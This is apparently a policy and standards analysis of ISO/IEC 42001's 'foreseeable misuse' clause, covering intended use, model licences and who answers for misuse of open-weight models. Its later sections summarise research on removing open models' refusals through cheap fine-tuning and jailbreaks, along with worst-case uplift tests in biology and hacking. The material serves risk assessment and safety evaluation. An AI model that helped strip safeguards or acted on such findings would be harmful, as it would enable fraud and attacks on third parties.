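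The clause also lacks the word "reasonably", which appears in Guide 51, the CEN and CENELEC guide and ISO/IEC 42005. This gives the wide reading only limited support. Its supporters can argue that ISO meant to cover more than those documents do, but ISO may have dropped the word by accident or to save space. In any case, "reasonably" limits how far an organisation must look for misuse, not what kind of person it must look for. Fraud with a chatbot is reasonably foreseeable by any normal standard. The missing word could matter for a very rare misuse, such as help with a biological attack, which a provider might say it could imagine but not reasonably expect.

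A better argument is that the assessment covers more kinds of harm than Guide 51 does. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scam may have suffered no harm in that sense, since nobody has injured her or damaged anything she owns. But Clause 6.1.4 requires a provider to determine consequences for individuals, groups and societies, and losing one's savings is clearly a consequence for an individual. ISO wrote the clause for a broader set of problems than injury and damage, so there is less reason to import a definition made for those.

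The guidance on societal impacts supports the same reading. Aviso Consultancy's notes on assessing these impacts under ISO/IEC 42001 list possible effects on national security and "misinformation for political gain". A provider can hardly assess the second without considering people who spread falsehoods on purpose, so it would be strange to let the provider assume that every user acts in good faith. The list does not prove that "misuse" includes crime, however, because political misinformation is often lawful, and a system can affect national security even when people use it as its designers intended.

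The reason for ignoring abuse also fits AI less well than it fits knives. A knife-maker can do almost nothing about stabbings, but the provider of a hosted model has several ways to hinder criminals, even if none works perfectly. A provider that releases open weights loses most of that control, which makes the knife comparison stronger, but it can still decide before release what the model learns and whether to publish the weights.

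Supporters of the narrow reading can point out that ISO/IEC 42001 contains very little about hostile users outside clause 6.1.4. If the committee had wanted every certified organisation to consider criminals, it would probably have included controls for that purpose. The standard also applies to small businesses, such as a florist with a chatbot. Under the wide reading, the florist must consider whether anyone might use the chatbot for fraud, although a sentence or two should be enough if it only answers questions about flowers.

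### The exception for security

The exception for security in the CEN and CENELEC guide gives the wide reading some support, though less than its proponents might like. People buy locks mainly to keep burglars out, so a lock-maker can't reasonably ignore burglary. In a footnote to their diagram of the kinds of use, CEN and CENELEC acknowledge that some areas "focus on this misuse", and they name security again.

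Most of a general-purpose model is like a knife, a tool that people can use for good or bad purposes. But its refusals and the filters around it are like a lock, because they exist partly to stop people with bad intentions. Assessing a hosted model's refusals while assuming that nobody will try to get past them would make little sense, so jailbreaking fits the exception quite well.

The exception fits other crimes less well. Security standards typically protect a system and its owner from an attacker, whereas a fraudster uses a working system to attack somebody else. Some criminals don't need to defeat any safeguard, because they can ask for an ordinary-looking letter and use it to commit a crime. ISO/IEC 42001 is also not mainly a security standard. The exception shows that standards writers sometimes consider criminals, but not that SC 42 meant "foreseeable misuse" to include them.

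### Intentional misuse of medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses almost the same definition as Guide 51. The catalogue entry *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), reproduces the wording and includes a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". On a first reading, this seems to include crime, since misuse that can be intentional can also be criminal.

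A definition of foreseeable misuse can cover intentional misuse without covering crime. The Johner Institute gives the example of a patient who shares a lancet, the small blade for drawing a drop of blood, with family members. He deliberately ignores the instructions, which say that each lancet is for single use, but he isn't trying to hurt anyone and probably thinks he is saving money. His misuse is intentional but in good faith, so even a reading that excludes crime covers it. CEN and CENELEC accept that reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional, but still exclude unlawful use.

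A second medical standard, IEC 62366-1, covers how to design devices so that people can use them without making dangerous mistakes. It excludes "abnormal use" from its scope. The Johner Institute breaks abnormal use down into three conditions: the user acts, or fails to act, on purpose; the conduct violates normal use; and the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the user interface. The examples include sabotage and gross negligence. A hospital technician who switches off a ventilator's alarms because they are distracting would also qualify.

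IEC 62366-1 leaves out saboteurs because it is about interfaces, and a clearer button will not stop them. That exclusion does not by itself mean medical-device makers can ignore sabotage. According to the Johner Institute, foreseeable abnormal use still falls under ISO 14971, which deals with risk in general. The institute says ISO 14971 covers the "bad user", while IEC 62366-1 assumes a good one. The bad users it describes, however, are people who skip the required training, ignore safety instructions or use a device for some other purpose, and it does not discuss someone using an infusion pump to commit murder.

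This comparison is a problem for the CEN and CENELEC guide, which likens abuse to abnormal use in IEC 62366-1. If abuse is like abnormal use, and ISO 14971 covers abnormal use whenever it is foreseeable, then at least one major safety standard requires manufacturers to consider some of what CEN and CENELEC would let them ignore. ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to ISO 14971 than to IEC 62366-1 because it covers risk management, not user interface design. The medical standards therefore give the wide reading modest support, most of it from their treatment of sabotage and very little from the word "intentional".

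### The definition in the EU's AI Act

Article 3(13) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system that does not accord with its intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

This definition is closer to Guide 51 than to the later European guide or the draft of ISO/IEC 42005. It does not require the user to act lawfully or in good faith, and it is not limited to intended users. Read literally, it covers a fraudster whose behaviour the provider could reasonably foresee. A court could still give the phrase its traditional product-safety meaning, because EU lawmakers took it from that field and did not expressly mention crime.

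The Act's reference to other systems goes further than Guide 51, which considers only human behaviour. For example, one company's software agent might send thousands of requests to another company's model and obtain answers that the second company never meant to give. This could count as misuse under the Act even if no person chose each request. The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 also looks beyond people, though to a lesser extent, because it allows intended users to include information systems.

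Article 3(13) defines the term for the Act's duties, not for ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published first. But a provider subject to both would find it awkward to tell a regulator that fraud was a foreseeable misuse and then deny it to an auditor.

### How the readings apply to the three cases

The two sides agree about the father who trusts a wrong answer about his daughter's medicine, because he used the system as intended. If the provider had told users not to ask about doses and he had asked anyway, his question would have been a foreseeable misuse on either reading, because worried parents predictably ignore such warnings and he acted lawfully and in good faith.

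The readings do differ on the jailbreaker who wants scam messages, and so do the two versions of the narrow reading. CEN and CENELEC would call his conduct abuse because he knows that fraud is unlawful. Under the draft of ISO/IEC 42005, the result depends on whether he is an intended user. The provider designed the chatbot for the general public, he opened an account as a member of the public, and some members of the public predictably commit fraud. His jailbreak could therefore count as reasonably foreseeable misuse under the draft, even though its definition looks like the narrowest. The provider might reply that it designed the service for honest members of the public, but then it could exclude any unwelcome behaviour by describing its intended users as people who don't behave that way.

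| Case | Lawful use in good faith (CEN and CENELEC) | Behaviour of intended users (ISO/IEC draft) | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A father trusts a wrong answer about a dose | Covered as intended use | Covered as intended use | Covered as intended use |
| A father ignores a warning not to ask about doses | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A customer jailbreaks the hosted model to write scams | Not covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
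| A stranger fine-tunes downloaded weights for fraud | Not covered | Depends on who the intended users are | Covered |
| A stranger fine-tunes downloaded weights to help build a weapon | Not covered | Depends on who the intended users are | Covered if the provider can foresee it |

Someone who downloads the weights is harder to classify under the draft, because it is unclear who the intended users of an open-weight release are. On the wide reading, this doesn't matter, because the provider only has to ask whether it can foresee that someone will fine-tune the model to commit fraud or build a weapon.

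To judge whether a misuse is reasonably foreseeable, CEN and CENELEC recommend looking at experience with the same or similar products, information about accidents, and common human behaviour. The Johner Institute suggests a stricter test, under which a misuse that has occurred once counts as reasonably foreseeable. Fraud is clearly foreseeable under both tests. Building a weapon with a model's help would not meet the Johner test if nobody has yet done it, but failing that test does not make a misuse unforeseeable. A provider that tests its own model for help with weapons would also find it hard to claim that it had never considered the possibility. The institute warns manufacturers not to confuse failing to anticipate something with dismissing it as unforeseeable.

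The narrow reading oddly treats identical jailbreaks differently depending on the user's purpose. A novelist might jailbreak a model to make a fictional swindler more convincing. She breaks the provider's rules on purpose, but lawfully and in good faith, so the provider would have to assess her jailbreak but not that of a real swindler who typed the same words and received the same answer. An assessor who studied the novelist's jailbreak would discover the weakness that the swindler could exploit, but would have to leave the most serious consequence out of the record.

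### What would a definition settle?

The wide reading, which includes deliberate crime, is the better interpretation of ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands. The clause contains no exception for crime, the assessment covers harms well beyond accidents, and the documents that support a narrower meaning do not control the standard. The narrow reading is still arguable, because the phrase "foreseeable misuse" has a long history in product safety and SC 42 itself drafted a narrower definition for its later guide.

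SC 42 could end the disagreement about motive with an official interpretation, or with a definition in the next edition of ISO/IEC 42001. The wording would matter, because several existing definitions would not settle the dispute. Guide 51's definition does not mention crime, so each side could keep its reading. Adding the note that misuse can be "intentional or unintentional" would cover the patient with the lancet but not necessarily the fraudster. The AI Act's definition supports the wide reading but does not expressly mention unlawful use either.

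The draft definition from ISO/IEC 42005 would shift the argument from motive to who the intended users are. The wording from CEN and CENELEC would settle the question by excluding anyone who knowingly breaks the law, but it would remove malicious fine-tuning and jailbreaking for fraud from the one clause that names misuse. A provider might still have to consider them under other clauses, for example if it had adopted an objective of preventing fraud. SC 42 could instead settle the question the other way by adding a short note that foreseeable misuse includes unlawful and malicious use, whether by the people the system was designed for or by anyone else.

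Even with a clear definition, deciding what is "foreseeable" would require judgement. Medical device makers have had a definition, but Naveen Agarwal, who writes about risk management in that industry, reports that they still struggle to decide what is reasonable and what counts as readily predictable behaviour. He adds that the answer can differ between markets, which makes the task harder for companies that sell in several countries. A provider that publishes weights for anyone to download would have to consider all of those markets.

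## What is the intended use of a model that anyone can download, and who answers for it?

Misuse is any use other than the intended one, so a provider must decide what a model is for before it can work out how people might misuse it. A stepladder's purpose is easy to state, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so its provider may describe its purpose as "linguistic research", as "any lawful task", or hardly at all.

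### A purpose the provider writes for itself

Under clause 6.1.4, a provider cannot leave a foreseeable use out of its impact assessment by stating a narrower purpose for its model. Suppose a provider states that its model is only for linguistic research, and a clinic downloads it anyway to summarise patients' notes. The clinic has gone beyond the intended use, but clinics predictably and lawfully try such things, so the provider has to assess the consequences as foreseeable misuse. If it had described the model as a general assistant, it would have had to assess the same consequences as intended use.

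A narrow purpose can still matter under clause 6.1.1, because a provider that considered only intended use could plan only for linguists.

Legal scholars met the same problem in the EU's AI Act, which classifies AI systems partly by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) describes how "general purpose AI system", once a rarely used term, became central during the drafting of the Act as a term for systems without a fixed purpose. It also cites a survey in which 13% of European start-ups were unsure whether the draft definition covered their own products. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares the lawmakers' task in its subtitle to fitting a square peg into a round hole, and refers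 to "models without an intended purpose".

The final Act partly avoids the problem. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Whether a system is "high-risk" still depends partly on its intended purpose, and the category includes lawful but sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to regulation.

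Lawyers disagree about whose intention counts. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the view that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) puts more of the burden on the provider. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

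ISO/IEC 42001 has no such rule, but an auditor could borrow the method and read a provider's advertisements alongside its terms of service. This would not make fraud an intended use, since the draft is about uses that a provider might plausibly want to sell. But intended use and misuse are still hard to separate, because the Commission defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose, then lets what is reasonably foreseeable help decide what that purpose is.

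### What model cards, use policies and licences say

A downloader can learn what an open model is for from up to three documents. A model card describes the model, its abilities and its limits. An acceptable use policy lists what people may not do with it. A licence gives legal permission to copy, run and change the weights, sometimes with conditions.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. About three-quarters had safety-specific fields in their documentation, but these often contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content and did not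 describe what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed. More popular models did not have fuller documentation. Documentation varied mainly by developer, and Meta and Google covered safety topics more fully than most.

Permissive licences, which let people use a model for almost anything, covered 61.4% of the sample. The most common, Apache 2.0, was written for software and covered 223 models. Another 17.8% had custom licences that included use restrictions, such as Meta's licence for its Llama models. Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the sample, had a separate use policy.

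Under Apache 2.0, people who pass a model on must, among other things, include a copy of the licence and mark the files they have changed, but the licence does not restrict what they use the model for. A licence that bans using the model for fraud or weapons gives the provider more evidence of the use it intended, although it may not give the provider much more power to stop misuse.

| | Apache 2.0 | A licence that bans listed uses |
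|---|---|---|
| Who may run and fine-tune the model | Anyone | Anyone who keeps to the terms |
| Fraud | A crime, but no breach of the licence | A crime and a breach of the licence |
| What the provider can do about a fraudster it identifies | Report him to the police | Report him, and also try to enforce the licence |
| What the licence reveals about intended use | Very little | Some uses that the provider does not intend |

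Chae and colleagues doubt that a policy published beside a permissive licence binds anyone. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, which leaves little legal room for a separate list of bans. The Open Source Initiative will not approve a licence that excludes a field of activity. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website only links to and that users may never have seen. Even a custom licence may be legally weak, because a licence is usually a permission under copyright, and model weights may not qualify for copyright if no human wrote them.

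The documents can also contradict each other. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. But it releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and neither the licence nor the model cards mention the policy. Someone who read only the licence would conclude that Alibaba had no view on how people should use Qwen.

To reduce such conflicts, Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with a use policy attached to the licence. They concede that a provider would still struggle to detect violations or to pursue people in other countries. But they think a policy can still set expectations, and websites that host models can remove ones with a record of misuse.

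### When everyone is an intended user

Fine-tuning is an expected use of a model released under a permissive licence, since providers often publish weights so that other people can adapt them. Someone who trains away the model's refusals has done only what the licence allows, and may have a good reason, such as writing crime novels. Whether the fine-tuning is malicious depends on what they intend to do with the resulting model.

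If a model's licence is open to everyone, perhaps everyone is an intended user. This would matter under the ISO/IEC 42005 draft, which limits reasonably foreseeable misuse to the predictable behaviour of "intended users". A permissive licence would then include fraudsters in what looked like the narrowest definition. A licence that banned fraud might exclude them, because the provider could say it never intended them to use the model. That seems backwards, since a provider that forbade fraud would have less to assess than one that forbade nothing.

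Another flaw in the argument is that permitting anyone to use a model is different from intending it for everyone. A provider could name researchers and software developers as the intended users in its model card and treat the licence as a statement about copyright only. The argument also has no effect on the version of the narrow reading that CEN and CENELEC support. That version excludes crime because it is unlawful, and a licence cannot make it lawful.

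By this argument, nothing counts as misuse, because everyone is an intended user and the licence permits everything. The provider would then have to either call fraud an intended use, which is absurd, or exclude unlawful conduct, as CEN and CENELEC already do.

Clause 6.1.4 covers the consequences of deployment and intended use as well as of foreseeable misuse, and the first two are a better way to bring malicious users into the assessment. Suppose a hobbyist removes a model's refusals and publishes the new version for novelists, as the licence allows. One potential consequence is that a fraudster will download it and use it for fraud. That fraud belongs in the assessment as a consequence of a lawful and expected use, and nobody has to decide whether it counts as misuse.

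An impact assessment is about what may happen to people, and the pensioner loses her savings whoever is to blame. A supporter of the narrow reading could object that the fraudster's free choice breaks the causal link between the hobbyist and the pensioner's loss, as lawyers sometimes argue when they assign blame. But that reasoning would let a provider ignore almost any harm that involved another person's decision.

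A use policy has a different effect under the wide reading, in which foreseeable misuse includes crime. A provider that forbids fraud and weapons has shown in writing that it anticipated both, so it can hardly leave them out of its impact assessment as unforeseeable. But a provider cannot make fraud unforeseeable by leaving it out of the policy.

### Is a file of weights an AI system?

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not be one. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find out how people use the terms "AI model" and "AI system". They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models and related terms, and many of the documents left the boundary between models and systems unclear.

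One proposal defines a model as its trained parameters, or weights, and its architecture, the structure that determines how the parameters turn an input into an output. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Filters on requests and answers are therefore usually part of the system but not the model. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone trains and attaches to a model, counts as part of the model.

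ISO and the EU also distinguish models from AI systems. ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard on which ISO/IEC 42001 relies, describes AI systems as containing a model. A recital in the AI Act states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, which may have different providers with different duties. However, Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 definition by Sharkey and colleagues under which a model alone can be a system.

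On the majority view, a provider that uploads only weights has published a component rather than an AI system. The provider could therefore argue that clause 6.1.4, which covers AI systems, does not apply to the upload.

The argument is clever but weak. Before release, the provider has almost certainly run the model in a system of its own to test it. Clause 6.1.4 also covers consequences that can result from the "development" of AI systems, and people download weights to build such systems. The standard expects organisations, including AI developers, to determine their role. Certifiers don't seem to have accepted the argument either. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM holds a certificate for the management of its Granite language models, which it releases under Apache 2.0.

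The distinction is still useful, because an assessment of a hosted system with its filters provides little information about the weights alone. Sun and colleagues note that a model can pass rigorous safety tests and then behave differently once somebody builds it into a new system. They support a proposal that providers document exactly where their model ends.

The boundary can also affect who gets punished. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the app rather than the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had drawn out the obscene replies. Malicious fine-tuning is harder to classify this way because the person responsible changes the model itself, so the fault lies in a model, but in that person's version of it.

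### Who holds which role after a stranger modifies the model?

ISO/IEC 42001 names several roles an organisation may have in relation to an AI system, and ISO/IEC 22989 describes them in detail. As URM Consulting paraphrases them, a provider supplies products or services that use AI systems, and a producer designs, develops, tests and deploys AI systems. A customer uses them, a partner performs specific tasks for a producer, and a subject is anyone the system affects. A "provider" in ISO's sense therefore need not have developed the model it supplies.

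Nothing in the list is specifically about someone who downloads a model and changes it. The closest fit is probably as follows.

| Party | Probable role in ISO's terms | Duties under ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trains and publishes the model | Producer, and provider if it supplies the model as a product or service | Yes, if its certificate covers this work |
| Firm that the company hires to prepare training data | Partner | Only if it is certified too |
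| Stranger who fine-tunes the weights and uses the result | Producer and customer | None in practice |
| Business that hosts the changed model for its clients | Provider | Only if it is certified |
| Pensioner who loses her savings | Subject | None |

A stranger who downloads and modifies the model is not a partner, because nobody has engaged him to do anything. Calling him a producer has no practical effect, because a fraudster will not apply for a certificate. His new role does not automatically cancel the original provider's role, and the standard has no rule for when a modified model stops being that provider's concern.

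CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under July 2025 Commission guidance on EU law, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is large enough. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 90 days to train, that would mean about 30 days on the same machines.

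Very few individuals could reach that threshold, and someone who wants to remove a model's refusals does not need to. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications take negligible computing power. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* identifies another gap. A person can make a model much more capable by building a harness, which is software around the model that lets it use tools or work through a long task. This involves no training, so the person never becomes a provider under the computing test.

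These gaps matter less when the parties know each other. Sun and colleagues accept that companies in a supply chain can divide their responsibilities by contract, provided each obligation falls on an identifiable organisation.

### Should the publisher answer for what others do?

People disagree about whether a company that publishes a model has any responsibility when someone uses it to commit fraud, though few doubt that the fraudster is responsible.

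Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against relying on restrictions. He thinks that if governments limit open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and foreign suppliers, where their activity is harder to see. Most countries also cannot train advanced models of their own, and open weights let them adapt AI to their own languages and institutions. By a count he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. He says legal liability falls most concretely on those who deploy modified models, platforms that host them, and people who cause foreseeable harm by misusing AI at scale.

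Holding the deployer liable works well when a business sells a modified model, because victims can find the business and sue it. It does much less about misuse by an anonymous person, and Gomes accepts that liability leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. He would still give publishers some duties, such as safety evaluations before release, and would add controls in the chips that run the models.

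Researchers also worry that duties on publishers would discourage open work. Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that compliance costs and legal uncertainty could chill scientific inquiry, and they acknowledge that compulsory disclosure can harm competition. A large company can pay a team to write assessments, while a university laboratory may give up on publishing. They reply that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that restrictions can target a few dangerous uses. This is convincing for model cards and use policies, which take little work to write, but less so for liability, which could ruin a small developer and which they leave outside the scope of their paper.

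The argument for holding the provider responsible starts with its loss of control after release, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among the reasons that the risks of open models are hard to manage. The provider's last certain chance to prevent harm therefore comes before it publishes the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software companies in the United States have at times passed the management of risk to their users, which works badly when users lack the practical control to manage it.

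Gomes's side has a serious reply to this. *Open Technical Problems* also concedes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. If so, a duty to prevent misuse before release might in some cases be a duty not to release, and much of the loss would fall on the hospitals and researchers who would have used the model. Gomes adds, correctly, that people can also remove a hosted model's safeguards if the provider offers fine-tuning, though the provider can inspect the training examples and withdraw the altered model. How much either point matters depends on how much harm a given release would add, which is an empirical question.

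Several recent works divide responsibility according to control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats a finished AI product as a stack of layers and would make each participant liable for failures in the layer it controls. A company could not escape that liability by naming someone else as the product's owner. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues against making one party responsible for everything, because no single organisation understands or controls the entire chain.

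Publishing a model's weights passes control to whoever downloads them. On this principle, the provider answers for a careless decision to release, and a stranger who uses the model to commit a crime answers for the crime. Blaming one does not excuse the other. The principle doesn't settle how careful the provider has to be, and there is still no agreed answer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a developer's internal governance as the foundation and calls for equivalent processes among those who adapt or host a model, but it leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes.

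ISO/IEC 42001 requires less than either side fears or hopes, since clause 6.1.4 does not make a provider compensate victims or guarantee that strangers won't misuse its model. A provider can believe that criminals deserve all the blame and still write down what they are likely to do with the model. It can record Gomes's points in the same document, including who would lose access if it kept the weights private. The provider's lawyers may be wary of this, because a written prediction of fraud could later help a victim show that the company knew the risk when it published the weights.

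## How easily can an open model be turned to harm, and how much does it add?

A provider that includes fraud or weapons in its impact assessment still has to judge how likely they are, because clause 6.1.2 requires it to assess the "realistic likelihood" of a risk as well as its consequences. For an open model, that depends on how hard the model's refusals are to remove and how much more a criminal can do with the result than without it. There is strong evidence that people can remove refusals cheaply, but much less about how much harm follows.

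### What it costs to remove a model's refusals

In April 2026, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and several other institutions published tests of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model that initially refused every request in a standard set of harmful ones. After an expert had spent about ten hours and less than $500 of computing power on it, the model refused only 5%, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

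OpenAI got a similar result with its own open model, gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Most criminals lack OpenAI's staff and equipment, but the Kimi experiment suggests that an attacker can do this without them.

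Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to spend even $500, because they can download one that someone else has already altered. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. One uploader claims that an altered version of GLM-5.3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and that highly motivated criminals are the concern, but a fraudster can download an altered model without having that skill.

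Some attackers jailbreak a model instead of changing its weights. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, tried a common jailbreak on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June 2026, and found that it may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. But the safeguards of any open-weight model "can be circumvented when self-hosted" (NIST, 2026). A good score against jailbreaks therefore helps an assessor judge the risk of misuse by customers of a hosted service, but is of very little use in judging the risk from someone who runs their own copy.

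Several testers also found that recent open models refused little to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights.

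Anthropic reached the harshest verdict on GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, but two government institutes and a non-profit reached similar conclusions about other open models, which makes it more credible. Closed models can be misused too. In October 2026, the publication Transformer ran a story by Stokel-Walker headlined "Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election".

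### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before August 2025, developers releasing open models mostly reported refusal rates. These rates describe the model as published and don't show what it could do for someone who had removed the refusals. To find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become, Wallace and colleagues modified it themselves before its release, as a determined attacker would.

The researchers imagined an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialist training data and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They applied OpenAI's own training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They examined biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a high level of that capability.

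For biology, they trained the model to stop refusing and then to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable program. They did not publish the altered models.

They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model. They also used a fixed threshold, which OpenAI calls "High" capability. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold.

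The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

Refusals can also make test scores misleading. On a test that asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused. The altered version scored higher than the human experts, whose baseline was about 20%, though it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from the browser, which suggests that an attacker with much less than a million dollars could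 achieve a good part of it.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made very little difference. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version did better than o3 on any of the tests. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems rather than hacking itself: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

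OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model had not reached High capability in either field. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

Wallace and colleagues name many limits to their study. They had little training data for some skills, such as attacking real flaws that nobody has discovered, and they gave the model only basic tools. They did not try to restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. They altered only their own model, so they probably underestimated the rival open models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio took part in some of the tests.

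Other researchers have since repeated parts of the exercise on stronger models. The researchers who tested Kimi K2.5 removed its refusals, and Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic did the same with GLM-5.3, which then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, so it thinks its figures slightly underestimate them.

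### Hacking by the open models of 2026

The cybersecurity results in OpenAI's study are now badly out of date. UK AISI tests models on a 32-step attack against "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a month later, reached step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

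The best American models did much better, averaging 28.5 steps, and two of them finished the attack, one in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, since nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

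Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. In 41 tests on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did in about 20.

GLM-5.3 followed in August and was much better at this kind of work. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview so capable that it initially gave access only to trusted defenders. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, using flaws whose fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

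Price affects uplift too. UK AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was also much weaker on this test, but a criminal who can run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run may accept a lower success rate. Defenders can use the same models at the same prices to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

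### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory?

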